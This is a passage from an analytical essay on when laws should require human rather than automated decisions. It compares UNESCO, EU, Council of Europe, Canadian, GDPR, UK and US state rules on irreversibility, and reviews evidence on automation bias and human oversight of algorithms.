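An error rate also doesn't show whether the errors are independent. In August 2025 Waymo released new software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, puts the number of affected vehicles at 3,067 and the share with the defect at 100%. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but thousands of them don't start doing so at once because of a single change.

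The same uniformity made the fault easy to correct. Waymo updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November, after 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Retraining that many human drivers would have taken longer.

That update didn't end the problem. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant, a person in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The software had stopped the car correctly and the person consulted made the mistake, though one incident can't show how often that happens.

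When decision-makers' errors are correlated, a person wrongly rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the others. Suppose two banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers. If their errors are independent, both banks refuse the same borrower in only 1% of cases, but if they use the same model, that rises to 10%. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

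Buying models from different suppliers may do little to prevent shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82, so they mostly went wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The models were older, and their training data may have included some of the answers. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models will fail together on hard questions even if nothing else connects them, and that in any such study, how excessive their agreement looks depends on the baseline the researcher picks.

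That matters for explaining the correlation, but less for someone who appeals from one model to another, because she gets the same wrong answer either way. She needs a reviewer whose mistakes differ from the first model's. That reviewer may be a person or a second model, since *Monoculture Robust Learning* also describes research showing that equally accurate models can disagree about the same individual.

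### The harm that remains after correction

A machine that makes fewer mistakes than people can still leave more permanent errors if fewer of its mistakes are corrected. Suppose officials make 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, and colleagues, appeals or complaints correct 60% of them, which leaves 200. A machine makes 300 errors in the same number of decisions, but people correct only 20% of those, which leaves 240.

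Software's mistakes could be corrected less often than an official's for ordinary reasons. A claimant may argue with an official but give up when a screen shows a refusal. Officials may check the files of a colleague they know is careless but assume that the software is right. And if the appeal office uses the same software, it will tend to repeat the mistake.

The example doesn't show that a legislature should bar the machine, because improving the appeals may save more people than returning the decisions to officials. Correction rates depend heavily on how an institution handles appeals and audits. If people corrected a third of the machine's errors instead of a fifth, as many would remain as under the officials. If they corrected 60%, as they do with the officials' errors, only 120 would remain.

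A fair comparison also has to include two other kinds of harm. A corrected error does some damage before anyone corrects it, as when a family borrows money to get through a month without benefits. And people suffer while they wait for a decision, usually for longer when an official has to make it. Suppose a corrected error does a tenth as much harm as a permanent one, and 20 of the 10,000 people lose as much by waiting for an official as they would from a permanent error:

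| Harm, counted in permanent errors | Officials decide | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that nobody corrects | 200 | 240 |
| Errors that someone corrects later | 30 | 6 |
| Waiting for the decision | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 250 | 246 |

The machine now does slightly less harm. Whether to bar it should depend on the total harm that remains under each arrangement after people have corrected what they can. That total should include the harm of delay and weight each error by the damage it does. A bar is justified only if the total is lower with a person deciding than with the machine, either as it is or with a better appeals process.

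Delay can easily be the largest harm. Women with an abnormal mammogram often wait weeks to learn whether they have cancer. Marks, writing for the University of California, describes how researchers used AI to identify the women most likely to have it, so that those women could have imaging, an evaluation and sometimes a biopsy in a single day. Doctors still made the diagnosis, so the gain came from changing the order in which patients were seen.

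Utah is trying to remove the wait for a doctor from prescription renewals. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which Doctronic's AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians reviewing its output for the first 250 patients. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The physicians were Doctronic's own, and their agreement is a poor measure for this test because it doesn't show who was right in the other 9% or how many patients would have run out of tablets while waiting for a doctor.

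The test weakens irreversibility as a reason to bar machines from a decision. If nobody can correct any of the errors, the officials leave 500 permanent errors and the machine leaves 300. The officials' advantage in the example came entirely from mistakes that someone could undo. Irreversibility supports the officials only if people are better at catching their own mistakes before acting, for example because a second surgeon checks which kidney to remove. But the second surgeon could check the machine's choice too.

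Legislators would struggle to fill in the table because the studies of bail and driving count how many mistakes people and machines make, but not how many are later corrected. To use the test, they would have to require agencies to record successful appeals, audit a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, and measure how long people waited.

### What the total leaves out

Some objections to automation would not show up even in a perfect count of errors. The count would leave out a correct refusal given without reasons, and a defendant whom a machine correctly sends to prison, although Susienka would say that the machine's decision wronged him. When a decision depends on values, such as whether a frail patient should have a risky operation, nobody can count the errors.

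The total also doesn't show who is harmed. The officials' 200 permanent errors might fall on people more or less at random, while the machine's 240 all fall on migrants whose names the software confuses. A legislature could give errors more weight when they repeatedly affect the same group, but it would have to justify that on grounds of fairness, because error rates alone can't justify it.

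## How laws and official standards write the criteria

Few legislatures have the figures to compare the harm done by machines with the harm done by people. Their drafters instead pick a word, such as "irreversible" or "significant", and leave officials and courts to apply it. The choice of word affects which cases a rule covers. A rule about irreversible decisions would cover a photo app that deletes the only copy of a holiday picture, even though the loss is hardly significant. It would probably miss a bank that refuses someone a loan, because another bank may lend her the money next week. A rule about significant decisions would cover the loan refusal but probably not the deleted picture.

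### UNESCO's rule

The clearest official statement that people should make irreversible decisions is in the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted in November 2021. Under paragraph 26, a person should make the final decision ("final human determination should apply") when the impact is understood to be "irreversible or difficult to reverse", or when the decision may involve life and death.

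The Recommendation asks governments to apply it "on a voluntary basis", so one that ignores paragraph 26 breaks no law.

Paragraph 26 also sets no minimum for severity. Read literally, it would require a person to approve the deletion of a holiday picture. Under the preceding paragraph, measures should suit the context, which presumably exempts such trivial cases, but then someone must judge which losses matter. "Difficult to reverse" is vague too. It plausibly covers expelling a pupil in her exam year, and it might cover refusing a mortgage if the seller won't wait. The text doesn't specify how difficult a reversal must be, or whose view counts when a hospital thinks it can undo a decision and the patient disagrees.

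Paragraph 36 adds that "as a rule" nobody should cede life and death decisions to AI systems. That phrase, which paragraph 26 lacks, allows for exceptions such as the implanted defibrillator. Paragraph 36 reasons that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability. This argument concerns who answers for a decision and would apply equally to a reversible one.

UNESCO says a human should make decisions whose effects are hard to undo, and it attaches weaker protections to less serious decisions. Under paragraph 38, people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to put their case to a member of staff who can correct it. Under paragraph 40, they should get a meaningful explanation when the effect on them isn't temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low in risk.

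But paragraph 26 rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance at all, whether or not the effects can be reversed. UNESCO would object to a government keeping social scores even if it could delete them later.

### One criterion among eleven in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and regulates a longer list that it calls high-risk. The list includes marking exams, choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits and helping judges apply the law. When the European Commission decides whether to add a use to this list, it considers whether the effects can be reversed.

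Article 7 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to add a use to the high-risk list only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. To judge this, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how autonomously the system acts, how many people it could harm, whether those people can opt out, and how much good it might do. Another criterion is whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means of correcting it.

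A qualification in Article 7 leaves its reversibility criterion with little effect. Outcomes that adversely affect health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible, and those are the only outcomes the Commission is assessing. Suppose it is considering two kinds of school software, one that can wrongly lock a pupil out of her online lessons for a morning and one that can wrongly expel her. If both affect her right to education, Article 7 treats neither as easily reversible, although a clerk could restore her lessons in a minute.

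The qualification sensibly stops a company from arguing that its system is allowed to violate people's rights because someone can put things right later. But it also means that reversibility can rarely help the Commission choose between two candidates.

Adding a use to the list doesn't bar a machine from making the decision either. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence), override an output and stop the system. An employer could apparently satisfy this article with software that rejects applicants on its own, as long as a competent person supervises it and can step in.

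Article 14 comes closest to barring automated decisions when software identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. This requirement depends on the technology used, not on whether the person identified faces a lifetime ban from the country or just a conversation.

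The Act uses the words "serious and irreversible" in its definition of a serious incident. If an AI system causes a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, its provider must report it to the authorities. The phrase therefore triggers a report after the damage, but it doesn't require a human to make the decision beforehand.

A listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if the system poses no significant risk of harm. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives examples such as a system that performs a narrow procedural task or improves the result of work a person has already finished. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption.

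Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It did so through a law presented as a simplification, which negotiators were still redrafting in March (Council of the EU, *Third Presidency compromise text*, 2026).

### The Council of Europe's convention

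The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It binds only the states that ratify it. They must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, taking account of how severe and probable the effects are. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but each state decides which ones. The articles on risk don't mention reversibility.

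HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's voluntary method for assessing such risks, does treat reversibility as part of severity, along with scale and scope, much as the UN's principles for business do. Assessors rate permanent harms as more severe, and the state then decides what to do about them.

### How Canada counts it

Canada's federal government has gone further by scoring reversibility. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, assigns every automated system within its scope an impact level from I to IV. In the 2023 text, Level I decisions often have reversible and brief effects, Level II effects are likely to be reversible, Level III effects can be difficult to reverse, and Level IV effects are "irreversible and perpetual".

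A system may make decisions without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed rewording this rule but kept the division between Levels II and III. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its summary of the amendments in *Progress on AI in government* mentions more transparency, accountability and testing, but no change to who makes the final decision.

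Anyone reading the four descriptions would expect an irreversible decision to land in Level IV. But departments find their level by filling in a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions fall into six areas:

| Area | Maximum points | Share of the total | Level with full marks here and none elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13% | I |
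| System | 17 | 10% | I |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9% | I |
| Decision | 8 | 5% | I |
| Impact | 52 | 31% | II |
| Data | 55 | 33% | II |
| All six | 169 | 100% | IV |

Level II runs from 26% to 50% of the available points, and Level III starts at 51%, or about 86 points. The impact questions include ones about rights, dignity, health, money, the environment, reversibility and duration. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would score 52 out of 169, or 31%. That would place it in Level II, so it could decide without a person.

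Almost any real system would score some points outside the impact area, since it uses personal data. But a system with full marks for impact would still need about 34 points from the other five areas before a human had to decide, and those points don't depend on how badly the decision could hurt someone. In principle, a system with full marks in those five areas and none for impact would score 69% and need a human decision.

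The question about reversibility adds few points to an assessment's score. The questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) offers four answers: reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse and irreversible. In assessments that departments published under earlier versions, "reversible" scored one point. On the next question, about duration, brief effects scored one point and effects lasting some months scored two. If each step on the reversibility question also adds a point, "irreversible" would score four.

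Four points is 2.4% of the total and only three more than a system gets for fully reversible effects. In one of the same assessments, a system also got four points for exchanging data with other IT systems. An irreversible effect can therefore lead to a human decision only when a system is already within three points of Level III.

This happens because the answers are added up, so a low score on one question can offset a high score on another. If the Treasury Board wanted irreversibility to trigger a human decision, it could add an override, such as assigning Level III to any system whose effects were both "irreversible" and "very high", whatever its total. That would match the directive's description of Level IV far better than the sum does.

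A department can also lower a system's level by taking precautions. If it earns at least 80% of a separate set of 77 points for precautions, it can deduct 15% from the system's risk score. For example, a system that scores 100 points, or 59% of the maximum, is in Level III. The deduction brings it down to 85 points, or 50%, which puts it in Level II, where no person has to make the decision. The precautions include some that could make a mistake easier to undo, such as a working appeal, and some that could not, such as consulting colleagues or documenting the data.

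The Treasury Board may have noticed that its description of the impact levels did not match how they are calculated. An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* described the levels as "distinguished" by reversibility and expected duration. The May 2026 edition says they "also vary" with these, which is closer to how the tool calculates them.

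### Two systems that Canada graded

*Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), published by Canada's immigration department, IRCC, covers software that sorts work permit applications. The software can find an applicant eligible but can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. An officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. The department answered "yes" when asked if the stakes were very high, and "reversible" when asked about the effects. The system was rated Level II.

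Questions about data contributed 22 of its 52 points, and reversibility contributed one. The directive would therefore have let the software decide alone, but IRCC kept officers in charge for its own reasons.

The department justified answering "reversible" by arguing that people it refuses have 90 days to reapply, can go to the Federal Court, and often succeed later. But by the time a refused graduate reapplies, the employer who offered her a job may have hired somebody else, so she may lose the job even though the refusal is legally reversible. The answer did little harm here because the software only approves people, but it shows how a department can lower its score by pointing to an appeal without showing that the appeal works in time.

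Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a system that did replace human decisions. The department had a backlog of old unemployment insurance claims that might need recalculating. It used a machine learning model once to predict whether recalculating each claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that it could close the files where the benefit would stay the same. The department described the effects as reversible and brief, and this system was also Level II.

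In the worst case, the model would close the file of someone who was owed money. The losses were modest, and the department put the typical one at $300 and the average at $900. A claimant could challenge the decision, but it isn't clear how she would learn of the mistake, because once her file was closed, nobody did the calculation that would have revealed it. Most of these errors were therefore probably permanent.

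The department also reported that the model identified unchanged claims with 90% accuracy, and that only about 10% of claims were likely to change. If accuracy means the share of closed files that needed no change, closing every file without reading it would also have been about 90% accurate.

Officials did not consider any effect irreversible in either assessment. A rule for decisions with irreversible effects can have little influence if the department running the system decides whether its own mistakes can be undone.

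### Whom the directive covers

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It doesn't apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces, provincial governments, companies or national security systems, and departments can apply for exceptions. Under the 2023 text, a department that didn't comply could face any measure allowed by the law on federal finances.

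The directive covers a system, even a simple one, if it assists or replaces human judgement, but not if it applies a clear legal criterion. Software that rejects everyone under 18 because the regulations say so is therefore exempt, even if a wrong date of birth makes someone permanently lose a benefit. Irreversibility adds points only after a system is found to be within the directive's scope.

### Bans that rest on other grounds

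When governments ban a use of AI outright, they usually name the use. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits social scoring, reading the emotions of pupils and employees, and building face databases by collecting images indiscriminately. It also prohibits manipulating people or exploiting their weaknesses in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Those last two prohibitions depend partly on how severe the harm is, but none in the article depends on whether the harm can be undone.

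Article 5's rule on predicting crime is more like a bar on fully automated decisions. It prohibits using AI to assess a person's risk of committing an offence solely from profiling or personality traits. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Police also may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of live face recognition.

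In 2026, the EU decided to add bans aimed at AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or depicts child abuse. The Council of the EU (2026) explained in an April negotiating note that the compromise wording was meant to define the scope better and exclude harmless systems. Irreversibility may well have been part of the motive, since nobody can get all such images back once they spread, but prosecutors won't have to prove that the harm is irreversible.

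The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the government not use AI that poses undue risks, could discriminate, could have unduly serious negative effects on people, or could damage their human rights. One example was police acting against someone only because software rated that person highly likely to commit a crime. The proposal also mentioned effects that accumulate over time, which most rules omit. It did not mention irreversibility, although the directive has a level for irreversible effects.

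It is unclear whether ministers adopted the list. The risk section of the questionnaire that the Government of Canada drafted in spring 2025 has no question about such uses.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. It recommended an AI bill, a new regulator and risk-based rules for other uses. The committee's concerns included software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It argued that responsibility for preventing harm should lie with those best able to prevent it, often the developer rather than the organisation that bought the system.

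The committee attributed the danger in its summary to the opacity of AI systems and the speed and scale at which they can do harm. It also stressed that people who are harmed often have no effective remedy. This is close to a concern about irreversibility, but it places the fault in the legal system, which Parliament can change. The government had two months to respond, until mid-November.

### Significant effects in European data law

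The most influential rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR binds companies and most public bodies, and a breach can cost a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

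IAPP's *Automated decision making or automated decision execution* cites the European regulators' example of a legal effect, the cancellation of a contract. If a phone company's software wrongly cancelled a customer's contract, the company might restore it the same afternoon, but the cancellation would still have had a legal effect. Article 22 therefore covers many decisions that are easy to reverse. It wouldn't cover the deleted holiday picture unless losing it affected the owner about as much as a legal decision would.

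The article is worded as a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, which could mean that people have to claim it. In the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice counted credit scoring itself as a decision and treated the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects.

On this reading, Article 22 is a bar with three large exceptions. A machine may decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can then ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A bank that can show it needs automation to handle online loans may therefore automate those decisions, but must offer human review on request. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to widen the contract exception by making clear that a company may rely on it even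 where a human could have made the decision.

A company can also avoid Article 22 by involving a person, since the decision is then no longer "solely" automated. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* quotes guidance from the European regulators that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), recommends checking first whether the person has the authority to change the outcome. One of its examples is an official who uses an automated report to decide on a prisoner's request for parole.

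Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, looked at recruitment software. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers believed they were using the software only as decision support, but the evidence suggested they were making solely automated decisions. Whether a decision is solely automated depends on what the person does with the output, so a company can start making such decisions without changing its software, for example by giving its recruiters too many applicants to consider.

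### Britain and the American states

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the GDPR's definition of a significant decision, one with a legal or similarly significant effect, but changes when such decisions can be automated. A decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement". Since February 2026, most significant decisions, including those in consumer credit, can be solely automated if the people affected are notified and can request human review.

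The older, stricter approach still applies to sensitive data. Suppose an employer's software rejects one applicant because of gaps in her work history and another after analysing his medical records. The law allows the first rejection with safeguards, but forbids the second unless the applicant explicitly consented or the employer meets narrow legal conditions. The difference depends on the kind of information the software used, since both applicants lost the same job and both losses are equally hard to reverse. Ministers can also make regulations about which decisions count as significant and what counts as meaningful human involvement, so the rule can change without a new act.

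American states have tended to list the decisions they regulate. Colorado's 2024 AI law defined a "consequential decision" as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on someone's access to education, work, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. If an AI system was a substantial factor in refusing someone, the organisation had to give reasons, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. It could skip the appeal if a delay might endanger the person's life or safety, an exception that is rare in law.

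In August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the start of its AI law from February to the end of June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, adding to the uncertainty over these rules.

California's privacy regulator has similar rules for businesses covered by the state's privacy law. From 1 January 2027, businesses must follow them when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in a "significant decision", meaning one about loans, housing, education, employment or health care. The business must notify people beforehand and must generally let them opt out of the automated decision unless it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn it. A person counts as involved in the decision only if they know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have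 the authority to change the decision.

An opt-out gives people a choice that a bar would deny them. An applicant who trusts software more than a landlord can let the software decide, while another applicant can insist on a person. But to opt out, people have to understand the notice and act on it. Separate state laws on medical insurance go further by requiring a clinician to make some refusals.

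### Where irreversibility makes a difference

The eight instruments compare as follows:

| Instrument | What triggers the duty | What it requires | Does it bind? | Role of irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's Recommendation | Effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse; life and death | A final human decision | No | A trigger |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | A listed use with a significant risk of harm | A system that people can oversee | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | One of eleven criteria for adding uses |
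| Council of Europe convention | Risks to rights, democracy or the rule of law | Assessing risks and considering bans | States that ratify it; the risk method is voluntary | Part of severity in the risk method |
| Canada's directive | A score of 51% or more | A final human decision | Most federal departments | One of 65 questions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similar effect | A bar, with exceptions that mostly lead to human review on request | Yes | None |
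| UK act of 2025 | The same, without meaningful human involvement | Notice and human review on request; a bar for most uses of sensitive data | Yes | None |
| California's rules | Technology replacing people in listed decisions | Notice, and an opt-out or a human appeal | Yes, from January 2027 | None |
| Colorado's 2024 law | AI as a substantial factor in a listed decision | Notice, reasons and an appeal | A state law, postponed in 2025 | None |

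Only one of the eight laws and standards treats irreversibility as enough to require a human decision, and that one is voluntary. Under three others, officials weigh or score it along with many other factors, and the remaining four do not include it. Binding rules that keep decisions from machines therefore almost never rely on irreversibility, although it is the reason people most often give for doing so.

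Drafters have a practical reason to prefer significance to reversibility as a test. A bank knows before anyone applies that it will be deciding on loans, so it can tell in advance which rules apply. It can't know how reversible a refusal will be, because that depends on whether the applicant can borrow elsewhere and how quickly an appeal would be decided. A test based on the type of decision is also harder to evade. The GDPR requires the bank to offer an appeal, whereas under Canada's scoring a department can cite an appeal as a reason for needing fewer safeguards.

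But a test of significance does not separate decisions that can be reversed from those that cannot. A refused credit card and a refused mortgage may both count as significant, and both then carry the same right to a review, usually after the automated decision. A later review is adequate for the credit card, but much less useful to a family whose house has gone to another buyer by then. A legislature could use significance to decide who is owed a review, and irreversibility to decide which of them must get it before the decision takes effect.

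## What a required human decision achieves

UNESCO's Recommendation and Canada's directive both require a person, rather than a machine, to make certain decisions. This rule prevents mistakes only if the person sometimes rejects the machine's advice and is usually right when they do. If a benefits officer accepts every recommendation, claimants get the same decisions they would have received from a fully automated system, but wait longer for them.

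### What the policies ask people to do

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen, including Canada's directive, stress that a person must keep discretion over the result. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the word precisely, but they suggest that the person should be able to overrule the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its output.

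Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. London police officers who checked the matches from a live face recognition system believed them three times as often as they should have. American judges often overruled risk assessment tools, mainly to jail defendants whom the tools would have released. Explanations of a system's output sometimes made people more likely to trust it when it was wrong.

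The evidence about judges is the weakest of this evidence, because a judge who jails more people than the tool recommends may be considering something the tool leaves out. But Green also cites studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is much harder to defend.

He thinks better training can only help so much, for a reason the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave in 1983. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check the machine.

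### Doctors who accept wrong advice

Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over other evidence, can take two forms. A pilot may overlook a fault because no alarm sounded, and a doctor may order the wrong treatment because the software recommended it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment from the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to look at suggestions from GPT-4o, then a widely used model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors used the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians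 Wrong*.

Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. That gap is an average over six cases, and the flawed suggestions appeared in only three of them. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed suggestions lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases where they appeared.

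The experiment had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have done alone. Half of the suggestions in the flawed group were wrong, far more than a doctor would get from a good model, so we can use the result to estimate how much a wrong suggestion hurts but not how often that happens.

Warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Some doctors were shown the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. But the light's colour was based on the average rating given by three other AI models. Since different models tend to make the same mistakes, the light may well be green for the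 errors that matter most.

Wrong AI advice can mislead experienced specialists too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes pathology experts who estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure didn't make these wrong changes more common, but it did make the resulting errors larger.

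### People, machines and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved results where people outperformed the AI and worsened results where the AI outperformed people.

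Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers have since built a version that updates itself and covers only generative AI. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reported results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters test the AI by itself, and results varied a great deal between studies. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three recent medical trials that fit this pattern, in which doctors working with a model did not reliably beat the model alone.

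The value of a human decision depends on what it replaces. A legislature choosing between an official alone and an official aided by software has fairly good reason to add the software. If the software is better than the official, giving the official the final decision will, on average, produce more mistakes than letting the software decide alone.

An experiment with skin specialists allows a closer look at why. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, and could change their minds. The assistant's own results follow from the counts that Chanda and colleagues give:

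| Who answers | Correct out of 736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctor after seeing the assistant's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| Assistant alone | 644 | 87.5% |

The doctors corrected 31 of the assistant's 92 mistakes. But they gave a wrong final answer to 67 of the 644 questions it had answered correctly, so their review left 36 fewer correct answers than the assistant had given alone.

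Suppose a machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes but spoils a share *s* of its correct outputs. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if *c* × *e* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*). For these doctors, *c* was about 34% and *s* about 10%. That would have been good enough if the assistant had been wrong a third of the time, but it was wrong only an eighth of the time. If a better machine erred in 2% of cases, a reviewer who caught a third of its mistakes would do more harm than good unless they spoiled fewer than about one in 150 of its correct outputs. (This counts all mistakes equally, whatever harm they do.)

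The doctors relied heavily on the assistant's sources. When their first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, but they are a problem for any law that treats an explanation as a safeguard. But Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained its answers. Explanations probably make people more likely to accept both good and bad advice, so they help most when the advice is usually right.

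### Call workers who overrode the score

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on its child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records about the family. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or higher, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

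For a time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the recorded values, so workers saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose scores were too low, but only about 30% of the others. Of the families investigated, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15% of the others. Workers investigated families whose correct score was in the highest band about equally often whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

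They were worse at disregarding scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families the tool placed in the highest band, and 57% of those it placed there by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers could hear the allegation and open the original records, they had time to do so, and they had learned the job before the tool arrived. The errors were also detectable, since anyone who opened the file could see the history that the tool had missed. A bad prediction made from correct records would be much harder to spot. Workers who have never done the job without a score may also be less able to question it.

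In a later trial, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) gave child protection teams in another American county a similar score for a random selection of reported families. The teams could ignore the score. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the scored families, although the teams investigated no more families than before. They didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the tool saved them from searching for the family's history, so they could focus more on what the caller had just reported.

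Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the score would have done alone. They calculated this instead of testing it because legal and practical obstacles ruled out letting the algorithm decide for real families.

Information probably explains the difference between the call workers and the skin doctors. The doctors read the same question as the assistant, so they could add only their own judgement, which was less accurate than the assistant's. The call workers knew what the caller had said, which was information the tool didn't have. They may lose this advantage, since a newer system could listen to the call.

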